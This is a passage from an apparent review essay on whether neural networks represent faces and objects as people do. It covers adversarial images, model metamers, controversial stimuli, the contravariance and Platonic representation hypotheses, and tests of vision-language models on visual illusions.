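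In both studies, learning to identify faces did not produce the best match with people. Jiahui and colleagues' final identity layers matched people less well than earlier layers did, and Daube and colleagues' identity-trained networks matched them less well than networks that had to reconstruct the whole face. One explanation is that a network can identify people from a few isolated features and discard the rest. But Daube and colleagues tested resemblance to only four co-workers and could detect only features that their face generator controls. Even if a person and a network used equivalent features, that would not establish strong equivalence, since they could combine those features by different steps.

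### Prediction scores and controlled experiments

In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that prediction scores can't replace controlled experiments. Photographs differ in many ways at once, so a high score on a large set of them doesn't show which differences mattered. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature, keep the others constant and check whether people and the network respond alike. If the researcher in the bird example had changed only the sparrow's colour, she would have found the problem.

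Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, add that networks with high RSA scores fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology. If high scores showed that networks represent images as humans do, these networks should also account for those experiments. The paper still recommends using RSA, but on pictures that researchers have altered to test a theory.

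Results are more mixed in some sets of experiments. Object-trained VGG-16 reproduced six of the dozen phenomena that Jacob and colleagues tested alongside the Thatcher effect. A failure is also evidence only against the particular network tested, with its particular training.

Controlled experiments can mislead in the same way as prediction scores. The imaginary classifier that identifies people by the shade of a small patch shows a face inversion effect and the highest possible Thatcher index, though it has almost nothing in common with human vision. It would do badly at predicting people's judgments of a large and varied set of photographs, so a broad test can reveal that a model passed a narrow one by accident. Experiments with a few artificial pictures also can't show how much of everyday vision a model explains.

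These points support using both kinds of evidence, but Bowers's main claim still holds, because using a broad set of photographs doesn't remove a confound that runs through all of them. A researcher can address such a confound by working out in advance what distances each hypothesis predicts. For the birds, she would calculate one set of distances from colour and another from shape, then choose pictures for which the two sets differ. She could then see which set better matches people's judgments and which better matches the network's embeddings.

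*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test that applied similar reasoning to two networks that relied on different features but had similar embeddings by a standard measure. Researchers synthesised images that lacked the usual combinations of features but produced the same embeddings in one network as the original images. On the synthesised images, the two networks' embeddings were far less similar.

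## Images designed to separate models from people

A researcher can work out by hand which pictures would separate two hypotheses when there are only three birds and two features. For networks with millions of weights, she needs a program that finds or makes such pictures, using the networks' activations as a guide. Adversarial images make a network give a wrong or absurd label. Model metamers produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural picture does. Controversial stimuli make two or more networks disagree.

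### Why ordinary pictures rarely separate good models

Two networks that each label 98% of 1,000 photographs correctly can disagree on at most 40 of them. They give the same label to each of the others, so comparing those labels with people's answers can't show which network is more like people.

A more accurate network isn't necessarily more human-like. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. These traces are informative because owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network could be more accurate than one that, like people, ignores the traces.

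*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar problem with internal distances. Two randomly chosen faces that differ a lot in 3D shape or sex usually also differ in colour and skin texture. This may be why very different models predicted people's similarity judgments about equally well, and close to the noise ceiling, in an earlier study with random faces.

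### Adversarial images

In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph could make an accurate network mislabel it. In a later example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after changes that people don't notice. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made "fooling images", patterns of bars or coloured static that a network labels as familiar objects, often with more than 99% confidence.

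*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* lists several proposed explanations, including that networks respond almost linearly to their input, so many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a category's score is the sum of VGG-16's 150,528 input values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every value changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.04.

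*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could work out the labels that networks had given to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each picture. In one version, participants instead said what the picture showed. The paper mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average person matched the network.

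| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: name the picture from 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: match one of eight patterns to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
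| Altered digits: choose from the nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first two columns of figures give very different impressions. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would meet this standard by guessing. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

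The agreement also came mostly from certain pictures. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, but for 21 of the 48 pictures agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a colour or a curve to rule out unsuitable labels. To test this, they showed people ten of the pictures with four labels each. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the other labels were random.

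The researchers chose these competing labels because they fitted the pictures, which partly explains the low agreement. But the network had the same labels among its 1,000 options and still chose "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images that networks labelled confidently, and people agreed with the networks at chance level. On pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks, two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

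Zhou and Firestone argue that limited eyesight may explain why people miss the change to the panda, but Dujmović and colleagues point to other images that mislead networks through plainly visible changes in an object's colour or pose. Subtle changes can also affect people. In the study that flashed altered cats and dogs, people's accuracy fell by less than 10%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports that such changes influence people.

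A narrower version of Zhou and Firestone's claim still holds. Many adversarial images contain visible features that fit the network's label, and people can use these features when given a list of labels. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that participants truly recognised most of the pictures. They compare the task to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, which doesn't require thinking that it is one.

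### Model metamers

Adversarial images test a network's final answer. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compares people with individual layers, using different pictures that produce the same response in a layer. In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. Similarly, an artificial unit that adds the brightness of two pixels responds the same way to 9 and 1 as to 5 and 5.

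The researchers made each model metamer as follows:

1. They gave a network a natural photograph and recorded its embedding *A* in one layer.
2. They gave the same network a picture of random noise and recorded the embedding *A*′.
3. A program changed the noise slightly to reduce the mismatch, ‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖, while the network's weights stayed fixed.
4. The program repeated this for 24,000 steps.

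A metamer was kept only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and their embeddings matched far better than those of random pairs of pictures. In a network where information moves only forward, two images that produce the same response at one layer also do so at every later layer, though their responses can differ at earlier layers.

If a layer discards only information that people also ignore when they recognise an object, people should be able to recognise its metamers. The metamers can look different from the original, for example in a background that doesn't matter for naming the object. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose one of 16 categories. They named about 89% of natural photographs correctly in a laboratory version, and online participants did at least as well.

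People usually recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the originals. Their accuracy fell for later layers, to near chance (about 6%) for the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the photographs. The result held for ten networks trained on labelled objects, including the two that then ranked highest on a Brain-Score benchmark of neural prediction. It also held for self-supervised networks and for networks trained on pictures with replaced textures to increase their shape bias.

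People recognised metamers more often when the network had undergone adversarial training, but still less often than natural photographs. In this method, a program alters the training pictures to mislead the network, which learns to give the correct label anyway. Random changes of the same size during training did not make the metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, how often people recognised a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with how well the network predicted activity in any of four visual areas of the brain.

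Other networks usually couldn't recognise metamers generated from a standard network's late layers either. The metamers they did recognise tended to be ones that people also recognised. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences that other networks don't, in addition to those it must ignore to do its task. The networks therefore differ from one another as well as from people.

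Each person may also have such peculiarities, which would make them a normal feature of recognition. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need them. Nobody can make metamers for a person by the same method, because it requires access to every connection and response. *MAME* instead explores metamers with feedback from human observers.

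Passing the metamer test would prove little by itself. A system that copied every pixel would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

### Making two networks disagree

An adversarial image is useful only if someone can establish the right answer. Golan and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing two networks with each other. If network A detects a 7 in a picture and network B detects a 3 instead, people can't agree with both, so their answers must count against at least one. The researchers score how controversial a picture is by the smallest of four numbers:

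controversy = min{*p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7)}

where *p*_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.2 to a 7 and 0.8 to a 3, the score is 0.8. If B also favours the 7, the score is low. Starting from random noise, a program changes the pixels to raise the score, and the researchers kept pictures that reached 0.75.

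Golan and colleagues compared the outputs of nine models of handwritten digit recognition with ratings from 30 people, who judged how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary ones. Each controversial picture was designed to make two models disagree. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the picture often looked meaningless to people although both networks confidently detected digits in it. A generative model used as a classifier best predicted people's ratings. For small photographs of objects, the best predictor was a network trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how typical they are. Neither model reached the noise ceiling.

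### Six networks and 864 people

Guo and colleagues extended the method from labels to distances between faces. They trained six networks with the same VGG-16 design, so that differences in design couldn't explain the results. Two learned to identify people, and two learned to compress and reconstruct faces. In each pair, one network trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces. The fifth learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the settings that produced a synthetic face, including its shape, skin texture, expression, pose and lighting. The sixth learned to name objects in ImageNet.

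Each participant saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged them vertically, from "same person" at the bottom to the most different pair at the top. The researchers also ranked the six pairs by the distance between their faces in each network, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Swapping two neighbouring pairs lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. For each network, they used the layer that best predicted the judgements of the other participants who saw the same faces.

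The first experiment used frontal synthetic faces, the second used synthetic faces with the heads turned, and the third used photorealistic faces from another generator. In the second experiment, the two faces in a pair always pointed in directions 45° apart. Each experiment had 12 sets of random pairs and 12 sets of optimized pairs, and 12 people judged each set, for a total of 864 people.

To optimize a set of faces, a program treated one network's distances as if they were a person's judgments. It adjusted the faces so that a second copy of that network, trained from different random weights, predicted those distances better than any of the other five networks did. It did this for all six networks at once. Using a second copy made the program less likely to exploit quirks of a single trained network.

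| Faces | Best networks on random pairs | Best networks on optimized pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal, synthetic | No significant differences | Inverse rendering, objects, identity from photographs, reconstruction from photographs |
| Turned, synthetic | Inverse rendering, identity from synthetic faces, reconstruction from photographs | Inverse rendering, reconstruction from photographs |
| Photorealistic | Identity from photographs | Identity from photographs, objects |

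The benefit of optimizing the image pairs is clearest in the first row. On random frontal pairs, no network differed significantly from any other. On optimized pairs, four networks predicted people's judgments better than the two trained to identify or reconstruct synthetic faces. One of those two had identified new pictures of its synthetic people with 99.95% accuracy, yet its distances between similar synthetic faces matched people's judgments less well than the object network's did.

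Inverse rendering, which separates pose and lighting from the shape and texture of the face, had the advantage when the heads were turned. Reconstructing varied photographs also requires a network to encode pose. On photorealistic faces, networks trained to classify real photographs did better. When Guo and colleagues combined all the experiments, the networks trained to do inverse rendering, identify people in photographs and classify objects did best, with no significant difference among them. They suggest that human face perception infers the causes of a face's appearance and discards variation that doesn't help tell people apart.

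Similarity between training and test faces may explain part of this pattern. The inverse-rendering network was trained on faces from the same generator that produced the test faces in two of the three experiments, and the combined analysis gave each experiment equal weight. It did less well on photorealistic faces, where networks trained on photographs did best. The object network had no such advantage with synthetic faces, which makes its place in the top group more surprising. The researchers also trained each network on only one version of its task. The layer that best matched people changed from one kind of face to another, so no single layer can be treated as a model of how humans encode faces.

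No network reached the noise ceiling. Guo and colleagues measured the gap on a transformed correlation scale, where going from 0.50 to 0.66 is a step of about 0.24 and going from 0.50 to 0.78 is a step of about 0.50. For frontal faces, the best network fell short by 0.14 on random pairs and 0.25 on optimized ones. For turned faces, the gap was about 0.50 on random pairs and 0.47 on optimized ones.

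### Pictures that nobody normally sees

Someone could object that purpose-made images lie outside what people or networks normally see. Training on photographs does not teach a network to classify coloured static, and people have had no practice in naming it.

Golan and colleagues regard this as a reason to use such images. Many different networks can learn to label familiar kinds of pictures correctly, so their differences appear only when they have to generalize beyond their training. This argument is convincing for the claim that a network encodes images as people do in general, but less so for a claim about everyday photographs alone. A layer might arrange photographs in a human-like way and still fail to separate them from noise, and the metamer test can't rule that out.

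The objection applies least to Guo and colleagues' study. They limited how far a synthetic face could depart from the average, used a face detector to keep the photorealistic ones face-like, and discarded sets with unnatural faces. The large gap for turned heads also appeared on random pairs, so optimization didn't create it. Within each experiment, the networks ranked in largely the same order on random and optimized pairs.

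Optimized pairs still give a poor estimate of how well a network matches people on typical faces. The program chooses them to make networks disagree, so the networks can't all match people closely. The best model can also differ between optimized and ordinary pictures. In Golan and colleagues' test with photographs of objects, the network that also estimated how typical a picture is did best overall, but a version of VGG-16 first trained on ImageNet best predicted people's judgments of the natural photographs.

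## Whether a demanding task forces one representation

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training alone changed how well the distances between a network's image embeddings matched people's judgments. If the task shapes the embedding this much, a sufficiently demanding task might be solvable with only one kind of embedding. A classifier that matched people on such a task would then have to represent images much as they do.

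### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this idea the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it. Far more kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than can sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Applied to people and classifiers, the argument has five steps:

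1. Task A is harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B.
2. The systems that can do A are therefore a subset of those that can do B.
3. The fewer systems can do a task, the more alike they are in the respects that matter for doing it.
4. Recognising objects in natural scenes is so hard that the systems that can do it must be very alike.
5. People and some networks can both do it, so they are probably alike in those respects.

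Cao and Yamins describe their principle as a tautology, but only the first two steps are true by definition, not the third. Suppose that three systems can do a task and that their encodings lie at 0, 5 and 10 on some scale. The average distance between two of them is 6.7. If a harder task rules out the middle system, the remaining two are 10 apart. Ruling out systems can therefore increase the average difference between those that remain, although it can't increase the largest difference.

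Cao and Yamins give two reasons for the fourth step. Researchers failed many times before they built networks that recognise objects well, and evolution and engineering independently reached similar solutions. The second reason depends on how similar the solutions are, which researchers have to measure. Cao and Yamins present the principle as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution.

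### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the bolder proposal that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on one statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They suggest three causes: fewer representations suit all the tasks as a network is trained on more of them, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

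The measure is the share of a picture's *k* nearest neighbours that two networks' embeddings have in common, averaged over all the pictures. If two networks share three of every picture's ten nearest neighbours, the score is 0.3. With ten neighbours and 1,001 pictures, two unrelated arrangements would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks in this way and found that networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than networks that did badly. They also gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions, and compared the two. Better language models aligned more closely with the vision networks, but the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

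They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one caption. A network learns to distinguish pictures that occur close together in time from pictures drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best embedding makes the similarity of two pictures equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

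PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) )

If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.05, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.01, and their PMI would be 0. Captions occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures do, so a network trained on captions learns the same similarities.

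Huh and colleagues accept that the proof strictly covers only observations that lose no information. Real captions and pictures do lose information, so they don't correspond one to one. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and a photograph of a face from the left doesn't show the right ear. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of more detailed captions agreed better with those of pictures, as their account predicts.

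Most of this evidence compares networks with other networks. For human perception, Huh and colleagues report that they can roughly recover the arrangement of colours people perceive from which colours occur together in pictures, or from which colour words occur together in text. Colours need only a few perceptual dimensions to describe, so they are much easier to match than faces or objects. The hypothesis also covers only systems trained for many tasks. A network trained only to match faces is a special-purpose system, and Huh and colleagues expect that such systems may use shortcuts.

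### A match in the wrong layers

Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, looked for convergence between the human brain and VGG-Face. They reasoned, as biologists do about wings, that if very different systems doing the same job develop the same feature, that feature is probably important for the job.

The researchers used recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of 33 patients and found 96 sites that responded more to faces than to places or patterns. The patients saw each picture for a quarter or half of a second and pressed a button when one repeated. The researchers then compared the distances between the brain's responses to different faces with the distances between each VGG-Face layer's responses to the same faces.

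The two sets of distances correlated significantly for two of the three sets of pictures, but only in the network's intermediate layers. In the final layers, which tell people apart, the correlation was at chance. The match almost disappeared when the network had random weights, so it depended on training. But VGG-16 trained on objects showed a similar pattern, so the training didn't have to involve identifying faces.

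The matching layers encoded what a photograph looks like more than who is in it. They rarely placed a frontal view and a profile of the same person close together, and the match with the brain weakened when the network received turned faces. If the demands of recognising people had forced the network and the brain to agree, the agreement would probably have appeared in the layers that recognise people. The patients' task may partly explain why it didn't, since they could detect a repeated picture without knowing whose face it was.

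### Higher accuracy and a worse fit to the brain

The contravariance principle gained much of its appeal from studies in which networks that recognised objects better also predicted brain activity better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this trend had reversed. They used 135 networks to predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict neural activity less well. Self-supervised and adversarial training made no difference. The recordings came from only two monkeys, which saw 14 pictures each, but three other sets of recordings in the Brain-Score ranking showed the same trade-off.

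In a follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that the fit in the Brain-Score data improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and then declined. They also tested several hundred networks on a version of ImageNet for which human scores exist. Of these, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons only as well as a network from 2019.

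Any network that can score 85% can also score 70%, so scoring 85% is the harder task by Cao and Yamins's definition, and fewer networks can do it. The decline is consistent with this, and shows that as the set of solutions shrinks, the remaining ones can be less like the brain's, which may not be in the set at all. People don't spend their lives learning to apply ImageNet's labels to photographs from the internet, and a network can improve at this by using cues that people ignore.

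Linsley and colleagues found evidence of such cues. In an online game, people marked the parts of each picture they considered useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. As networks became more accurate, agreement again rose and then fell, and some accurate networks relied on backgrounds and watermarks.

The fourth step of the argument looks weaker when people's maps are used in training. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to name objects while also relying on the regions that people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others, and the researchers report that the method doesn't reduce accuracy. If so, a network can name ImageNet's objects accurately with either human-like features or quite different ones, and the task doesn't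 force it to use either.

### What brings networks closer to human judgments

*Human alignment of neural network representations* found a similar result using people's similarity judgments. A network's accuracy on ImageNet had almost no correlation (0.099) with how often it picked the same odd one out as people. Larger networks and newer designs agreed with people no more often, but the training data and objective did affect agreement.

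Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did do better in a control test where the odd one out was simply the picture from a different category. They had learned to group pictures by category, but this didn't make their similarity judgements more human in other ways. With a linear transformation fitted to people's choices, the networks trained on captions or on billions of labelled pictures matched people on 60% to 61.5% of triplets, against a ceiling of about 67%. The caption-trained networks had similar scores even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so more data of the same kind seems unlikely to close the gap.

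*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a more direct remedy, called AligNet:

1. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to a large network so that its odd-one-out choices, and its uncertainty about them, resembled people's.
2. They used this "teacher" to generate choices for a very large number of ImageNet triplets.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's choices, which changed the networks' own embeddings.

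They then tested the networks on three kinds of new human judgments. The middle columns of the table give the range of scores across networks.

| Triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| One category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two pictures from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

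Some scores exceed the agreement among people because the majority's choice counted as correct, and a good model of the average person can match the majority more often than individual people do.

The networks improved most on broad categories, where the worst one had been barely better than guessing. Before the training, one network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The networks' uncertainty on these triplets also correlated more strongly with how long people took to answer, at about 0.5, up from at most 0.18.

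These results count against the Platonic hypothesis in one respect. Before the training, capable networks with different objectives had quite different embeddings, and they became alike only after learning from the same human-like teacher. Huh and colleagues' measure could easily miss such differences because it compares only each image's nearest neighbours. Two networks can both give a lizard ten other lizards as its nearest neighbours, even if one places lizards closer to dogs and the other places them closer to cucumbers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbour-overlap measure.

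Another result gives the argument some support. After AligNet training, networks did better in 32 of 40 comparisons that required learning a category from a single labelled picture. Their accuracy on photographs chosen because they mislead networks also rose, by up to 9.5 percentage points. If human-like structure helps with such tasks, training on enough of them might push a network towards it. So far, though, this structure has come from human judgments, not from the networks' original tasks.

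### One function, several embeddings

Even a task that fixes every answer can leave the embedding open, as in the linear networks that Braun, Grant and Saxe analyse in *Not all solutions are created equal*. A small example shows what happens to this freedom when the task gets harder. A two-layer network receives two numbers for each picture, one for the animal's outline and one for its fur. It has two hidden units:

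first unit = outline + *c* × fur

second unit = outline − *c* × fur

The output is the average of the two units, so the fur cancels out and the output equals the outline for every value of *c*. If three pictures, P, Q and R, have outline and fur values of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), their outputs are always 1, 1 and 2, but the distances between the pictures in the hidden layer depend on *c*.

| Value of *c* | P to Q | P to R | Q to R |
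|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 7.07 | 1.41 | 7.21 |

The task becomes harder if the network must also produce a second output that equals the fur. The network with *c* = 0 can't do this, because its hidden layer contains no information about fur. The other two can, by subtracting the second unit from the first and dividing by 2*c*. The harder task therefore rules out one solution, as the contravariance principle predicts, but the correlation between the two remaining networks' distances is −0.48. The task determines which features a network must encode, but not how much each one counts towards similarity.

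Factors other than the task can determine the value of *c*. For example, a training method that also keeps the sum of the squared weights small would favour a value of about 0.71, because a larger *c* needs larger weights into the hidden units and a smaller *c* needs larger weights out of them. This is the kind of bias toward simple solutions that Huh and colleagues describe. People would end up with the same distances only if evolution and learning had a similar bias.

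In the example above, the harder task still allowed different representations. A defender of contravariance therefore can't dismiss it the way they can dismiss Kumar and colleagues' two skull-drawing networks, by replying that drawing one skull is an easy task with many solutions.

### A mathematical defence

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to turn the principle into theorems. They distinguish two kinds of match between layers of two networks. In a weak match, a linear transformation plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's. In a strong match, each unit in one network corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. They prove that, under certain conditions, if two networks match weakly at two neighbouring layers, they must match strongly at the earlier one.

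The reason is that real networks aren't linear. Suppose network A has two units with values *x* and *y*, and network B has units with values *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. A linear transformation converts one pair into the other. Both networks then replace negative values with zero. For a picture with *x* = −1 and *y* = 0, all four units become 0. For a picture with *x* = 0 and *y* = −1, A's units again become 0, but B's become 0 and 1. A's activations are now the same for both pictures while B's differ, so no transformation turns A's activations into B's. If the networks still match at the next layer, their units can't have been mixed in this way.

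Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many such nonlinear units a layer needs to solve it. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, a perfect weak match on both sides forces at least 80 units to match one to one. A second set of theorems shows that if two networks match at the end, their earlier layers usually match too, provided neither network has redundant units.

They cite experiments consistent with this. Networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights end up close to a weak match before each nonlinear step. In another study, recurrent networks trained on harder tasks processed information in more similar ways, even though their weights became more different.

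The theorems depend on assumptions that nobody has tested for brains. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains lack redundant units because these would waste energy, but they leave testing this to future work. They also assume that training doesn't lead networks to the rare exceptions to their result.

Even if the assumptions hold, the theorems don't imply that internal distances agree. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that two networks that compute the same function can have arbitrarily different distances between images, because one may contain more copies of a unit or give it a larger scale. Replacing negative values with zero doesn't remove a difference in scale. They propose correcting for such differences to recover a core geometry that depends on the task. This is reasonable if only the task matters, but people's similarity judgments also measure how much weight they give each feature.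 Someone who finds two faces alike because she gives little weight to skin tone represents them differently from someone who gives it a lot.

Another reply, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues could answer that they mean a network's model of that distribution. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, instead challenge the measurements of alignment. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their result to suggest that some of the apparent agreement comes from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations grows.

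*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds an objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, that better measurements wouldn't remove. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog, or fox at dusk" and always be right. Correlations between two systems' responses are consistent with both descriptions, so they can't establish that the systems represent the same thing.

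### Which tasks constrain the representation

The argument is strongest when it concerns the information a system must encode. A system that reliably tells two people apart must encode some difference between their photographs, and if it can do this across changes of pose, lighting and age, it can't depend on a cue that any of these changes removes. Each added demand rules out more shortcuts, which is a reason to expect that people and very capable general-purpose networks make many of the same distinctions.

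A demanding task gives much less reason to expect the same features or the same distances. Matching 84 pairs of photographs is a narrow task, and on Huh and colleagues' own account, a special-purpose network could solve it with shortcuts. ImageNet is much broader, but above about 70% accuracy, further gains seem to come from cues that the primate visual system doesn't use. Success on a task would be evidence of human-like representation only if people also perform the task and a network scores worse when it weights features differently from them. Predicting people's similarity judgments is such a task, but naming objects isn't, because a network can name every object correctly while representing lizards as similar to fruit.

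Cao and Yamins also argue that researchers should compare models with brains on difficult, natural tasks rather than simplified ones. This is compatible with Bowers and colleagues' case for controlled experiments, though the two proposals seem to conflict. A researcher can train a network on a demanding natural task, to rule out as many simple solutions as possible, and then use altered pictures to find out which of the remaining solutions it has learned.

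## Illusions and clinical vision tests given to vision-language models

Researchers can give a vision-language model and a person the same picture and question, then compare their answers without measuring any embeddings. They can therefore use tests that psychologists and doctors designed for people, including visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one open outwards and those on the other open inwards. The lines still look unequal to people who have measured them. Few systems would judge them unequal by accident, so a model that did might encode length somewhat as people do.

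But these models have also learned from text, which includes many explanations of famous illusions. A model that answers "the top line looks longer" may have recognised the figure and repeated what people usually report, and a model that answers that the lines are equal may be drawing on the same explanations. Tests of the Thatcher effect avoided this problem by comparing embeddings, but outsiders can't do that with commercial models because the developers keep the activations private.

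### Answers from memory

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, redrew ten well-known illusions so that nothing about them was illusory. One picture showed Müller-Lyer arrows of plainly different lengths, and another showed an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion. They made the same mistake with some of the simpler control pictures.

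In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They altered each classic figure so that the right answer changed, for instance by adjusting the relative sizes of two circles. They also made control versions of the original and altered figures, without the elements that cause the illusion. For each picture, they asked two opposite questions, such as whether the circles were the same and whether they were different, and a model had to answer both correctly.

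| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Average of the two | Control for classic | Control for altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 48.1% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 48.1% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same average score, but only GPT-5 nearly always failed when the figure changed. It detected the same changes in about half of the control pictures, so poor visual perception can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was recalling the textbook answer.

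Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 percentage points for the altered figures but fell by 84 points for the classic ones. They interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. However, a model that compared the sizes accurately would have done well on both. GPT-5 may instead have gone from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different".

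### One illusion, eight questions

These two studies mostly found models repeating facts about illusions. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested whether models also report the illusion itself, and whether what is in the picture causes them to report it. He drew 25 classical illusions in new colours, sizes and layouts. Each had a normal version, a reversed version and a control version without the elements that cause the illusion. For the Müller-Lyer lines, reversing means swapping the arrowheads so that the other line looks longer. He made four drawings of each version, for a total of 300 pictures.

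The model received each picture with eight forms of question.

| Form | Question about the Müller-Lyer lines |
|---|---|
| False fact | Which line looks longer, after a false statement that one of them is longer |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer |
| Warning | Which line looks longer, with a warning about deceptive appearances |
| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer |
| Illusion | Which line looks longer, after a statement that this is an illusion |
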